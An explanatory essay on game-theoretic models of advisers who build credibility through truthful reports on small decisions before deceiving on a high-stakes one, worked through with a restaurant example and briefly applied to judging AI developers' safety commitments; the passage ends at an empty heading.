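# Advisers Who Build Credibility on Small Matters to Exploit a Large One

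## What does it mean to build credibility on small matters and spend it on a large one?

An adviser can earn trust by reporting truthfully on minor questions, then use that trust to mislead on an important one. Economists study this pattern with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone of uncertain motives, and described when the trusted party benefits from exploiting that trust.

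In his book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter named Vincent who had a routine for parties of eight to twelve. When the first guest ordered, Vincent frowned, glanced around for the manager, then leaned in and confided that the dish was not as good as usual that evening. He suggested two others, both slightly cheaper. Once everyone had ordered, he offered to choose the wine, and the guests generally agreed because they now believed he was on their side. He recommended an expensive wine, which raised both the bill and his tip.

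The trick depends on the guests not knowing whose side Vincent is on. It also needs more than one piece of advice, so that the first can influence how they hear the second, and the pieces have to differ in importance. At Vincent's tables, a dollar or two was at stake in the starter and much more in the wine. The guests trusted him because he seemed to be acting against his own financial interest. He offered to choose the wine as soon as they had ordered, before anyone could taste whether his warning was right, and since he gave the same warning whatever the first guest ordered, it can hardly have been true every time. In the formal models, the listener finds out after each decision whether the advice was accurate, before the next piece of advice comes, and trust grows out of a record of accuracy.

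A simpler restaurant example is therefore more useful from here on. A guest dines there every Friday, when the kitchen offers fish and lamb. Only one of them is good each week, and it is equally likely to be either. The waiter knows which. He names a dish, she orders, and after a few mouthfuls she knows whether he told her the truth. Most Fridays only her own dinner is at risk, but one Friday she is choosing the menu for her daughter's wedding.

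The waiter is the *adviser*, the informed party who sends a message, and the guest is the *listener*, who acts on it. The adviser's *type* is his fixed, hidden character. A loyal adviser shares the listener's aims, and a disloyal one has opposed aims. His *reputation* is the probability she assigns to his being loyal. The *stake* of a decision is its weight in the payoffs. If an ordinary Friday has a stake of 1, the wedding might have a stake of 20. The *key decision* is the one whose stake is much larger than the others, in this case the wedding.

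### Why nobody listens to a known enemy

The waiter's advice is *cheap talk* because it is free to give and she cannot check it before she orders. Cheap talk can still carry information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that has to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm puts the odds at 50-50. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. If she instead wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from her claim and still puts the odds at 50-50. The firm gains 1 from an able person in the demanding job, 3 from a less able person in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Putting Sally in the demanding job is then worth 0.5 to the firm on average, and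 putting her in the undemanding job is worth 1.5, so she gets the undemanding job whatever she says.

Economists call that stand-off a *babbling equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy and the beliefs match how people behave. Because the firm ignores Sally, she has nothing to gain by making her messages informative, and because they are uninformative, the firm is right to ignore them. A babbling equilibrium always exists, even between people with the same interests, though Farrell and Rabin think it absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from what the words usually mean.

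How much talk can convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains that when their interests are close but not identical, vague statements can be credible even if precise ones can't. For example, an employee who wants to seem slightly more able than she is may be believed when she gives a broad range for her ability, but not when she gives an exact score.

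When interests are wholly opposed, even vague statements convey no information. Suppose the guest knows that the waiter bears her a grudge and gains whatever she loses. He says "fish" with probability p when the fish is good and probability q when the lamb is good. If p is larger than q, the word "fish" is evidence for fish, and she does as he advises. But then he does best to say "fish" only on lamb nights, which makes p zero and q one and contradicts the starting assumption. If p is smaller than q, she does the opposite of what he advises, so he does best to tell the truth, which is again a contradiction. Therefore p must equal q. If both are 0.7, for example, she hears "fish" on 70 of every 100 fish nights and 70 of every 100 lamb nights, so her odds remain even, as they were before he spoke. Crawford explains that if the listener could do better by responding to the message, her response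 would by definition make the adviser worse off.

The general result concerns payoffs, not beliefs. If the fish were good on nine nights in ten, a message could slightly change the guest's estimate of the odds without changing her order. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every cheap-talk equilibrium gives both parties the same payoffs as babbling. The notes include the caveat that this does not extend to people who merely rank the outcomes in opposite order. Two such people may disagree about how much worse one outcome is than another, and so can still agree about some gambles.

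The theory is also somewhat unsatisfying as an account of deceit. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, points out that the enemy's message is uninformative but nobody falls for it, whereas in practice people often fall for lies. He addresses this by letting some listeners be less than fully rational, for instance by taking statements at face value. Sobel (1985) keeps everyone rational but makes the listener unsure whether she is dealing with a friend or an enemy.

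### How doubt about loyalty lets a lie through

Suppose that two in three waiters are loyal and the guest cannot tell which kind she has. Even if every disloyal waiter lies, the advice is right two times in three. She follows it because that is better than the even chance she would have without it. The disloyal waiter's lie therefore works, but only because the loyal waiters' honesty makes the word "fish" worth believing. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) notes a similar effect in a model where some advisers share the listener's preferences and others lean in one direction. This mixture leaves more room for deception than a population of only biased advisers.

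The guest's opinion of the waiter changes as she eats. *Bayes' rule* is the arithmetic for changing it. Take 100 waiters, 50 loyal and 50 disloyal, and suppose that the loyal ones always tell the truth and the disloyal ones do so half the time. On the first Friday, 50 loyal and 25 disloyal waiters give advice that proves true. A guest whose advice proved true has one of those 75, and 50 of the 75 are loyal, so the waiter's reputation has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, if r is his reputation beforehand and t is the probability that a disloyal adviser tells the truth, then after a true report

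new reputation = r / (r + (1 − r) × t).

If the waiter's advice had proved false, his reputation would have dropped to zero at once, because a loyal waiter who knows the kitchen never gives false advice.

The answer depends heavily on t, which the guest can only estimate. If disloyal waiters are thinking ahead to the wedding and tell the truth every ordinary Friday, t is 1, all 100 waiters pass the test, and she learns nothing. Sobel discusses a two-round game in which one player misjudges t. Her opponent opens with the same move whether he is naive or calculating, but she wrongly assumes that a calculating player would open that way only half the time. She therefore puts the chance that he is naive at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, when it is still the 1/2 she began with. In the second round, the calculating player exploits her overestimate.

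An adviser who tells the truth half the time, at random, is playing a *mixed strategy*, which means he chooses between actions with fixed probabilities. This is rational wherever a predictable player would lose. Suppose the guest could, with some trouble, walk into the kitchen and look, and that a waiter she caught lying would be punished. If he never lied, she would never bother to look, so he could lie safely. But if he lied at every opportunity, she would look often enough to make lying too risky. In equilibrium, the waiter lies some of the time and the guest looks only when looking is not too much trouble.

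### A true statement can deceive

Everyday speech runs lying and deceiving together, and Sobel pulls them apart. A lie, on his definition, is a statement whose accepted meaning excludes what the speaker believes to be so. Nothing about the audience enters into it. Deception is about what the audience ends up believing: a message deceives if the adviser had some other message available that would have left the listener closer to the truth. He writes the condition as

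μ(m) = p × μ(n) + (1 − p) × ρ, with p at least 0 and less than 1.

Here μ(m) stands for the listener's beliefs after the message the adviser sent, μ(n) for the beliefs another message would have produced (which must give the truth some chance), and ρ for beliefs that rule out the truth. The listener is deceived when μ(m) is a mixture of μ(n) and ρ. When there are only two possibilities, this means that she gives the true one a lower probability than she would have after the other message.

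Suppose the restaurant earns more on fish. On fish nights the waiter says "fish", and on lamb nights he tosses a coin to decide whether to say "fish" or "lamb". A guest who knows this habit gives "fish" a 2/3 chance of being true, by the same calculation as before, and treats "lamb" as certain. If he says "fish" on a lamb night, he lies, and he also deceives her, because "lamb" would have given her the truth. She can be deceived in this sense even though her reasoning is correct. Over many Fridays, "fish" is true two-thirds of the times he says it, and this is one of the times it is false.

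Lies can also fail to deceive. If everyone who writes a letter of recommendation exaggerates and every reader discounts the praise by the right amount, the readers still end up with accurate beliefs. The known enemy is a more extreme case, because he may lie on half the nights of the year but cannot deceive a listener who ignores him.

For an adviser with his eye on a key decision, the opposite case matters more, where he deceives without lying. Say a disloyal waiter truthfully recommends the lamb on an ordinary Friday. He has told the guest everything she needs to know about dinner but misled her about himself, because his reputation rises to 2/3, whereas a lie would have exposed him by the end of the meal. If the question is whether he is loyal, his true statement meets Sobel's definition of deception. Sobel classifies the opening move in the two-round game the same way, since it leads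 the opponent to expect the wrong thing later. Sobel reserves the word "damage" for messages that leave the listener with a worse decision than another message would have. The waiter's scheming, if anything, improves the guest's Friday dinner. The damage comes at the wedding, and someone checking all the earlier Fridays for a lie would not find one.

People ask this question about companies that develop advanced AI because such a company can keep many easy safety commitments before it has to decide whether to halt a valuable project. Outsiders have to judge beforehand whether that record helps predict the decision. Many of these commitments belong to a *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. The commitment that would require a large sacrifice is the *pause pledge*, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if stated safety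 conditions are not met.

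## Why would a disloyal adviser ever tell the truth?

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel argues that a disloyal adviser loses all his later influence if he lies. The adviser therefore tells the truth whenever that influence is worth more to him than the damage he could do by lying today.

The Friday dinners and the wedding fit Sobel's game, which has two possible states in each round and stakes that differ between rounds. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) sets out the payoffs. The listener wants her action to match the state, and the disloyal adviser wants it to match the opposite state. Sobel assumes that the loyal adviser tells the truth.

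The assumption that a loyal adviser always tells the truth is fairly safe here. Morris points out that when the disloyal adviser's aims are exactly opposed to the decision maker's, a true report never harms a loyal adviser's reputation, so he has no reason to lie even if he cares about his reputation. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, built the assumption into their laboratory version of the game by having a machine that always told the truth play the loyal adviser.

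### What a lie is worth today

The guest can trust the waiter to different degrees, so we let her divide her order between the two dishes. We assume her loss is the stake multiplied by the square of the wrong dish's share of her order. Morris uses a squared loss of this kind because it makes her best choice simple. If she thinks the advice has a 70% chance of being true, the dish the waiter named makes up 70% of her order and the other dish 30%.

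Call that chance c. It combines the waiter's reputation r with the probability t that a disloyal waiter tells the truth:

c = r + (1 − r) × t.

With c at 0.7 and a stake of 1, true advice leaves her with a loss of 0.3 squared, or 0.09. False advice costs her 0.7 squared, or 0.49. The disloyal waiter gains whatever she loses, so a lie brings him 0.40 more than the truth would. In general,

immediate gain from a lie = stake × (c² − (1 − c)²) = stake × (2c − 1).

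A disloyal adviser gains nothing by lying when c is 1/2, because she splits her order evenly whatever he says, but he gains the whole stake if he lies when she believes him completely.

### Working back from the wedding

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last decision. Suppose the wedding, with its stake of 20, is the last decision the guest will bring to this waiter, so he has no use for his reputation afterwards. If his reputation is above 1/2, a disloyal waiter is certain to lie, and the guest is still right to lean towards his advice because, as far as she knows, he is probably loyal. At a reputation of 0.8, she orders 80% of the dish he names and loses 20 × 0.64, or 12.8, when he lies. Had she known he was disloyal, she would have split the order and lost a quarter of the stake, or 5. His reputation is therefore worth 7.8 to him at the wedding.

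A reputation below 1/2 doesn't help a disloyal waiter at the wedding. If he always lied, his advice would be false more often than true, so the guest would order mostly the other dish, and he would then do better to tell the truth. The only stable outcome is for him to tell the truth just often enough that c, the chance that his advice is true, is exactly 1/2. For example, if 25 of 100 waiters are loyal and a third of the 75 disloyal ones tell the truth, 50 of the 100 reports are true and the guest may as well ignore them.

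Now step back to an ordinary Friday before the wedding. One lie takes a disloyal waiter's reputation to zero for good, and from then on the guest splits every order evenly. He has to compare two amounts:

stake × (2c − 1), which he gains today by lying, and

the value of his later influence if he tells the truth, minus its value with a reputation of zero.

A disloyal adviser lies if today's gain is worth more to him than later influence, and tells the truth if it is worth less. Morris describes him as investing in his reputation when he tells the truth and exploiting it when he lies. Telling the truth works against his immediate interests. On a Friday when the guest trusts him completely, his honest report gives her a perfect dinner, whereas she would have lost a quarter of the stake if she had ignored him.

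Often, disloyal waiters can neither all lie nor all tell the truth in equilibrium. If the guest expected every disloyal waiter to lie this Friday, a true report would prove loyalty, and a waiter she fully trusted could do enormous damage at the wedding, so a disloyal waiter would tell the truth. If she expected them all to tell the truth, a true report would prove nothing. A waiter whose reputation was too low to be useful at the wedding could not improve it by telling the truth, so he would lie. In equilibrium, a disloyal waiter lies just often enough that lying and telling the truth benefit him equally. The guest allows for this by ordering less of the dish he names than she would if she were sure he was loyal.

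This can describe a restaurant even if no waiter tosses a coin to decide whether to lie, as long as a certain fraction of disloyal waiters lie on a given Friday and guests know roughly what that fraction is. Even that may be a lot to assume. Crawford thinks it is a stretch to expect people to know each other's reasoning well enough to keep such delicate mixtures in balance, especially when they meet only once.

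### Why he cannot simply wait for the wedding

The most obvious plan, the *deceptive tactic*, is to tell the truth until the key decision and then lie. A guest who expects this learns nothing from the honest Fridays, so the tactic differs from Sobel's theory, though the two sound similar.

Suppose the waiter starts with a reputation of 1/3, and his customer expects him to be honest on Fridays and then lie at the wedding. However many honest Fridays pass, his reputation stays at 1/3, which is too low to help him at the wedding. Since his honesty gains him nothing, he would rather abandon the plan and lie at an earlier dinner, while she believes him.

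The plan can work if his reputation starts at 0.8. She already trusts him enough to be fooled, and one earlier lie would ruin his reputation, so he stays honest until the wedding if it is important enough to him. Morris notes that when the adviser's information is perfect, there is always an equilibrium in which both types tell the truth early on, provided they care enough about what comes later. But if both types tell the truth on Fridays, his honest record only keeps her trust at 0.8. It could raise her trust only if some disloyal advisers would have lied by then.

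Salonen and Wiberg (1987) use a hiring game in *Reputation Pays* to show where the rise comes from. The game resembles a model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson rather than Sobel's, but reputation works in much the same way. A board fills a post for five terms. One candidate is a safe choice, worth 0.5 to the board each term. The other is more able, worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that he is loyal, meaning that he prefers its policy. If he is disloyal, he gets 2 in office for following the board's policy and 3 for following his own. Out of office, he gets 0 if the board's policy is followed and 1 if his own is.

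The board would hire the safe candidate if the job lasted one term, but it hires the able one when the job lasts five. In equilibrium, a disloyal hire always follows the board's policy in the first three terms, follows it half the time in the fourth, and follows his own policy in the fifth.

The board's estimate that the candidate is loyal stays at 1/3 during those first three terms. In the fourth, half of the disloyal candidates reveal themselves by following their own policy, and the board raises its estimate for any candidate who doesn't to 1/2. The board is then indifferent between him and the safe candidate for the last term, and chooses each with equal probability. This makes a disloyal candidate indifferent between the two policies in the fourth term. If he follows his own, he gets 3, then loses the post and gets 1, for a total of 4. If he follows the board's, he gets 2, then either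 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 4 in total.

The deceptive tactic would fail in this game too. If the board expected good conduct through the fourth term, its belief would still be 1/3 at the start of the fifth, and it would hire the safe candidate. The disloyal man would then get 2 + 1 = 3 by behaving well in the fourth term and 3 + 1 = 4 by behaving badly.

### When a lie becomes more likely

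A disloyal waiter is more tempted to lie when the current stake is large compared with later ones, so he may lie before the wedding. Say his reputation is 0.8 and the guest consults him about a christening lunch with a stake of 10, shortly before the wedding. If she trusted him completely about the lunch, lying would gain him 10, while waiting would protect only the 7.8 that his reputation is worth at the wedding. She therefore cannot count on honesty about the lunch, and some disloyal waiters would lie.

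A better reputation makes a disloyal waiter more likely to lie at the wedding. He lies half the time with a reputation of zero, two times in three at 1/4, and always from 1/2 upwards. But on an ordinary Friday just before the wedding, a better reputation generally makes him more honest, once he has enough for it to be useful at the wedding, because he has more to lose. This depends on the wedding mattering much more than the Friday dinner. If the two decisions had equal stakes and were the only two left, a disloyal waiter with a reputation above 7/8 would lie at the first, since she already believes nearly everything he says and a perfect reputation could add little.

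A longer relationship usually favours honesty, but how much depends on whether the disloyal party benefits from behaving well. The candidate in Salonen and Wiberg's game does, because he would rather hold office and follow the board's policy than not hold office. The reputation he needs to keep behaving perfectly halves with each extra term. If the board gives him only a 1-in-100 chance of being loyal, he follows its policy until seven terms are left, so in a relationship of 100 terms he behaves perfectly for 93.

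Sobel's disloyal adviser has no salary while he waits, and every honest dinner is a loss to him. If the waiter has a reputation of 0.8, being honest every Friday and lying at the wedding gets him 12.8 in all. Lying on the first Friday gets him 1 at once, 0.25 on each later Friday, and 5 at the wedding. With 28 Fridays before the wedding, the early lie brings a total of 12.75, so waiting is slightly better. With 29 it brings 13, and the guest can no longer rely on a disloyal waiter to stay honest until the wedding. When aims are exactly opposed, a long run of small decisions before the large one can therefore make the first lies come earlier.

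Sobel also describes a lending version, in which a borrower whose motives are uncertain can build up credit by repaying and then default. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt describe a related eight-round game, where the theory predicts that borrowers who would rather keep the money repay at first and default more and more often towards the end.

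### Does there have to be a last round?

Some of these results depend on a known last round. A disloyal waiter with a good reputation lies even about an ordinary dinner if it is certain to be the last, and Salonen and Wiberg can identify the term in which their candidate starts to waver only by counting back from the fifth and last. In the finite game in Galiani and Mettola La Giglia's *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a double agent's arrangement with two rival intelligence agencies must eventually collapse, partly because it unravels backward from the last round.

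A disloyal adviser can have reason to lie at the key decision even if he doesn't know when the relationship will end. Suppose the guest will keep dining at the restaurant after the wedding, but nobody knows for how long. The waiter still compares what he can gain at the wedding with what his influence over later dinners is worth. If those dinners are small and the relationship might stop at any time, the wedding outweighs them all, and he lies there as if it were the last dinner. Salonen and Wiberg suggest using probabilities to handle an unknown number of remaining moves. For the waiter, a dinner with a 50% chance of taking place counts half as much as one that is certain.

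### What happens when the assumptions change?

A disloyal adviser is most dangerous when his aims are exactly opposed to the guest's, but the guest's inferences are then simple because only false reports count against the adviser. If the disloyal waiter instead just wants to sell fish, whether or not it is good that night, a true report can count against him too. In Morris's model, which has an adviser biased in one known direction, recommending the fish lowers a waiter's reputation even when the fish is good, so a loyal waiter may avoid recommending it. Morris also considers a case with two kinds of disloyal adviser who lean in opposite directions. The loyal adviser can then be honest again, but only if there are just two possible reports. With a wider range, advisers would give middling reports to avoid looking like either disloyal kind.

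When aims are only partly opposed, the listener may even be better off not knowing whether her adviser is loyal. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, a board that doesn't know the able candidate's type can expect about 4.2 over the five terms. If it knew his type from the start, it would hire him only if he was loyal and could expect about 3.3, because it would lose the good behavior of a disloyal candidate protecting his reputation. Sobel's listener can gain in this way only on the dinners before a lie, when the adviser is honest because he expects to take more from her later.

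One lie is sure to destroy an adviser's credibility only if his advice can be checked perfectly. Morris says that if an adviser's information is perfect, or if he can prove afterwards what he knew, concern for his reputation can keep him honest. But when a forecast depends on judgement, an honest adviser will sometimes be wrong, so a disloyal one can pass off a lie as an honest mistake. Morris credits Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque with adding honest mistakes to Sobel's game. The timing of the check also matters. If the guest could not tell good fish from bad until a month later, after the wedding, no dinner could change her opinion of the waiter in time, and he would gain nothing by giving her good advice.

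It is easy to overlook the assumption that the adviser's type is fixed. Salonen and Wiberg, following Wilson, note that a reputation predicts behaviour only if past conduct is a guide to future conduct, and one of Wilson's conditions for reputation to matter is that the hidden information persists. Suppose one loyal waiter in ten changes sides between the last Friday and the wedding because the kitchen has started paying commission. A waiter's reputation of 0.9 on the Friday then falls to 0.81 by the wedding, although he has never told a lie. If types can change, exposure is also less final, because the waiter might have reformed and the guest has some reason to listen to him again.

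An adviser may hide something other than his loyalty. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy whose target knows that the spy is an enemy but not whether he has a secret source of information. The spy leaves the information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target begins to act more openly. The spy is patient like Sobel's adviser, but his target has no hope that he is loyal.

Sobel's listener also cannot pay the adviser according to how his advice turns out, or commit beforehand to responding to it in a particular way. Morris makes the same assumption and says that a listener who could do either generally would. A guest who could hold back a large tip until after the wedding would not have to rely on the waiter's wish to be believed next time.

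She might also ask a second waiter. If both know the kitchen and they disagree, she learns before ordering that one of them is lying, though not which. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, reports a theoretical result by the economist Marco Battaglini that two or more advisers can make full disclosure possible when a decision has several dimensions, but never when it has only one. In the laboratory, however, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022) found in *Trust me* that people with competing advisers did no better than people with a single adviser. The competing advisers lied a great deal, and the listeners did not realise how much.

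## How much does a truthful record on small matters prove?

A guest with only one waiter has little to judge him by except his record. A truthful record is weaker evidence of loyalty when disloyal waiters often tell the truth too, and more of them do so when they expect to gain something valuable by deceiving the guest later.

### One dinner before the wedding

Ettinger and Jehiel's laboratory game uses the same squared losses as the restaurant example, and the disloyal adviser again gains whatever the listener loses. Their game has 20 decisions, and they solve it numerically. The calculation below, which is not theirs, keeps their payoffs but has only two decisions, so it can be done by hand.

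The guest first takes a waiter's advice about an ordinary dinner, with a stake of 1, and then about the wedding, with a stake of W. Half of all waiters are loyal and always tell the truth. Let x be the chance that a disloyal waiter tells the truth about the dinner. Earlier examples assumed a value for x, but here we have to find it.

At the dinner, the advice is true with probability c = (1 + x)/2. A disloyal waiter would gain stake × (2c − 1) by lying, as before, so he gives up exactly x by being honest.

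After a true report, his reputation is 1/2 divided by (1 + x)/2, which is 1/(1 + x). That is above 1/2 unless every disloyal waiter was honest, so a disloyal waiter lies at the wedding and earns W/(1 + x)². If he had lied at the dinner instead, she would know what he was and split the wedding order evenly, and he would earn W/4. In equilibrium he is indifferent between the two plans, so

x = W × [1/(1 + x)² − 1/4].

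As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to 1 and the right side falls from three-quarters of W to 0. They cross once, so each value of W has exactly one solution.

| Stake of the wedding (W) | Chance that a disloyal waiter is honest at the dinner (x) | Reputation after one true report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

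The larger the coming prize, the less a clean record proves. Suppose 50 of 100 waiters are loyal and 50 are disloyal. If the wedding matters only as much as the dinner, about 16 of the disloyal ones tell the truth at the dinner, so 50 of the 66 waiters with a clean record are loyal. If the wedding matters 100 times as much, about 48 of the disloyal ones tell the truth, so the loyal share of waiters with a clean record is 50 of 98, barely above the original half.

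We can also measure the dinner's value by how much it reduces her expected loss at the wedding. Without the dinner, that loss would be a quarter of the stake, W. When W is 1, the dinner reduces the loss from 0.25 to about 0.21, counting the cases in which she catches a liar. When W is 20, it reduces the loss from 5 to about 4.97.

A disloyal waiter gains little by being honest at the dinner. His honesty raises his earnings at the wedding by exactly x, the amount that leaves him indifferent between honesty and lying at the dinner, and x is never more than 1. When W is 100, he earns about 25.96 at the wedding, while a waiter the guest knew to be an enemy would earn 25. The gain is small because the guest trusts the record less when more depends on it.

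All of this assumes she knows that the wedding is coming and that the waiter knows it too. If she instead judges his advice at the dinner as if nothing larger than another dinner were to follow, she puts his reputation at 0.76 when it should be 0.51, and his lie at a wedding with a stake of 100 earns him 57. Most of the danger in this example comes from a listener who judges the record without considering what the adviser was waiting for. Whether real listeners make that mistake is a question for experiments.

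### When most advisers are disloyal

Now suppose that only one waiter in five is loyal and W is 5. In equilibrium, out of every 100 waiters, the 20 loyal ones and 30 of the 80 disloyal ones tell the truth at the dinner. The other 50 lie, so the guest learns nothing about the food from a waiter's advice.

The share of disloyal waiters who are honest cannot be higher. If it were, a lie would benefit a disloyal waiter at once, while a clean record would leave him with a reputation below 0.4, which is no use at the wedding. The share cannot be lower either, because the guest would then start to favour the other dish.

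She does learn something about the waiter. Of the 50 who told the truth, 20 are loyal, so a true report doubles his reputation from 0.2 to 0.4. But that is still too low to help her at the wedding, where 5 of the 30 remaining disloyal waiters tell the truth, which again makes 25 true reports and 25 false ones. She learns nothing about the food from either message, and the result would be the same for any other value of W.

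In this kind of game, one true report can at most double an adviser's reputation, meaning the probability the listener assigns to his being loyal. The new reputation equals the old one divided by the chance that the report would be true, and in equilibrium that chance cannot fall below 1/2. An adviser who starts with a reputation of 1/100 therefore needs at least six true reports before the listener can think him more likely loyal than not.

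A longer record can prove more. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, four small decisions come before the key one, and one adviser in five is loyal. If the key decision has a stake of 5, the equilibrium leaves about 41 of every 80 disloyal advisers with a clean record after the first decision, 22 after the second, 14 after the third and 11 after the fourth. An adviser who has told the truth all four times therefore reaches the key decision with a reputation (the probability that he is loyal) of about 0.65. If the stake is 10, about 14 disloyal advisers are left at that point and his reputation is only 0.58. If the stake is 5 but just one adviser in ten is loyal, it is about 0.60.

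The listener's trust in the next piece of advice rises over the four small matters, then falls at the key fifth decision. At a stake of 5, she gives the first report a 39% chance of being false and the fourth about 8%. For the fifth, the chance jumps to 35%, although the adviser has only told the truth once more. She has good reason to rely on him almost completely for the fourth matter, because few disloyal advisers would waste their record on it, but every disloyal adviser who is left will lie on the fifth.

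A large prize can weaken the evidence from a clean record only so far. In their 2016 working paper, Ettinger and Jehiel point out that advisers who lie at the key decision after a clean record can never outnumber the loyal ones, because the listener would then do the opposite of what she was told. If one adviser in five is loyal, at most one disloyal adviser in four can use this tactic. After four truthful statements, the odds that the adviser is telling the truth at the key decision are still better than even, but they approach even as the stake grows.

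### Can a loyal adviser prove more?

This is unfair to the loyal waiter. He has told the truth and will tell it again, yet before a large wedding his guest trusts his advice only slightly more than a coin flip. Saying he is loyal doesn't help, because a disloyal waiter would say the same. If the disloyal type is an enemy of the kind in Sobel's equilibrium, the loyal waiter can do no better than keep telling the truth.

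Morris asks what happens when a loyal adviser chooses his words with his reputation in mind. His opening example is a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. So even if she cares only about good policy, she may recommend a policy she thinks mistaken so that he will listen to her later.

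In the restaurant version of Morris's model, the fish is good on half of all nights and the lamb on the others. The waiter no longer knows which is good, but has a *noisy signal*, an impression that is right with probability γ, between 1/2 and 1. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), Bénabou and Laroque's version of the game with honest mistakes, the loyal adviser always tells the truth, whereas Morris lets him choose whether to. The guest hears the advice, divides her order between the two dishes, and finds out afterwards which was good. She then does the same for the wedding, on a new night when the waiter has a new impression.

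A loyal waiter has the same aims as the guest and weights the two decisions as she does. A biased waiter wants her to order as much fish as possible, whatever the truth, and has his own weights for the two decisions. As an example, suppose γ is 3/4, half the waiters are loyal, and the biased ones care equally about both decisions.

At the wedding, neither type of waiter has a reputation left to protect, so the loyal one reports his impression and the biased one always says "fish". Only a loyal waiter would say "lamb", but he could be wrong, so if she hears it she still makes fish a quarter of her order. If she hears "fish", the amount she orders depends on how much she trusts him. Fish makes up 75% of her order if she is sure he is loyal, 58% if his reputation is 1/2, and 50% if she is sure he is biased. Reputation is valuable to both types because it determines how much fish she orders when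 they say "fish".

Suppose loyal waiters also report honestly at the ordinary dinner, while biased ones say "fish" every time because they care too little about the wedding to do otherwise. There are 80 waiters, 40 of each kind. On a night when the fish is good, 30 loyal waiters and all 40 biased ones recommend it. A waiter who recommends the fish is right, but his reputation drops from 0.5 to 30/70, or 0.43. If the lamb is the good dish, 10 loyal waiters mistakenly recommend the fish along with the 40 biased ones, and the reputation of a waiter who does so drops to 0.2. A waiter who says "lamb" has a reputation of 1 afterwards, even if he was wrong.

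So a loyal waiter who believes the fish is good can say so and the guest will eat better tonight, or he can say "lamb" and she will eat worse but take his word about the wedding. By Morris's formulas, he is willing to be honest in this example as long as the wedding matters less than about 12 times as much to the guest as the dinner. With the wedding stake of 20, honest reporting by every loyal waiter is no longer an equilibrium.

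That limit depends on what the biased waiter wants. If the wedding is worth ten times as much to him as the dinner, he says "lamb" about seven times in ten when he believes the lamb is good. He does this to build his reputation, as Vincent did when he steered his guests towards cheaper dishes. Saying "lamb" is now weaker evidence of loyalty, so a loyal waiter gains less by saying it falsely, and he stays honest until the wedding matters about 48 times as much to the guest as the dinner. Morris also finds that a biased adviser builds his reputation this way mainly when it is middling. If it is very high or very low, one report will hardly change it, and he usually pushes the fish.

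### When no information gets through

Beyond the limit, the advice may still carry some information. A loyal waiter who believes the fish is good then says "fish" on some nights and "lamb" on others. Morris proves that in any equilibrium where the advice carries information, the loyal adviser always says "lamb" when he believes it, the biased adviser says "fish" more often than the loyal one does, and saying "fish" always lowers the adviser's reputation.

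His second result is that if the later decision is important enough relative to the first, the first report carries no information. As loyal waiters care more about the wedding, more of them avoid saying "fish". Anyone who still says it looks more suspect, and the guest gives the word less weight. A biased waiter then loses reputation by saying "fish" and sells hardly any more fish, so he says "lamb" too. Once both types say "lamb" equally often, the word no longer shows that a waiter is loyal. The only equilibrium left is babbling, in which the guest learns nothing about the food or the waiter.

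Economists would usually expect the opposite. When the sacrifice needed to send a signal doesn't depend on whether people believe it, a person who cares more about proving himself will sacrifice more to do it, and the two types become easier to tell apart. But a false "lamb" spoils a dinner when guests believe it, and does less harm as they learn to ignore it. The loyal waiter's attempts to prove himself therefore reduce the sacrifice everyone else has to make to offer the same proof.

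Babbling is certain only when the first decision is unimportant compared with what follows. Morris finds some comfort in this, because reputation then destroys information where it is least valuable. But it is a problem for a listener who hopes to judge an adviser by how he handles small questions. A truthful answer on a small matter before a large one proves little in the two-decision example with an enemy, and it can prove nothing in Morris's model, because even the loyal adviser has then stopped saying what he thinks.

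Reputation matters less to an adviser whom the listener already trusts almost completely. When information is noisy, the listener can attribute an awkward report to an honest mistake or an honest opinion, so the adviser loses very little by giving it. As his reputation approaches 1, the minimum weight on the first decision that keeps him honest falls to zero. He can speak freely where a loyal newcomer with the same unwelcome opinion may keep it to himself.

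### Two different kinds of disloyalty

Sobel's enemy reveals himself when his advice proves false. Morris's biased adviser is often right, because he and the guest want the same thing on nights when the fish is good, but he reveals his bias by repeatedly recommending fish.

The two suspicions therefore call for different evidence. A guest should count how often the waiter was right if she fears an enemy, but how often he recommended the fish if she fears a fish salesman. Accuracy still makes some difference in the second case, since her trust falls to 0.43 after a correct "fish" and to 0.2 after a wrong one, but it falls either way. A waiter who recommended the fish ten times and was right each time could lose a little more of her trust with every recommendation.

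This also changes what a disloyal adviser has to give up to look loyal. The enemy must let the guest have good dinners, while the salesman must sometimes sell lamb. He loses some fish sales that way, but the guest may not benefit if the fish was better.

This kind of bias does not change how much fish the guest orders on average. She knows that some waiters push the fish, and she allows for it. The fish is good half the time, so across all nights it makes up half of what she orders in any equilibrium. A biased waiter can raise tonight's share by saying "fish", but in the long run he sells no more fish than he would by babbling. The guest is worse off because she orders fish on the wrong nights.

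### Should the listener keep a record at all?

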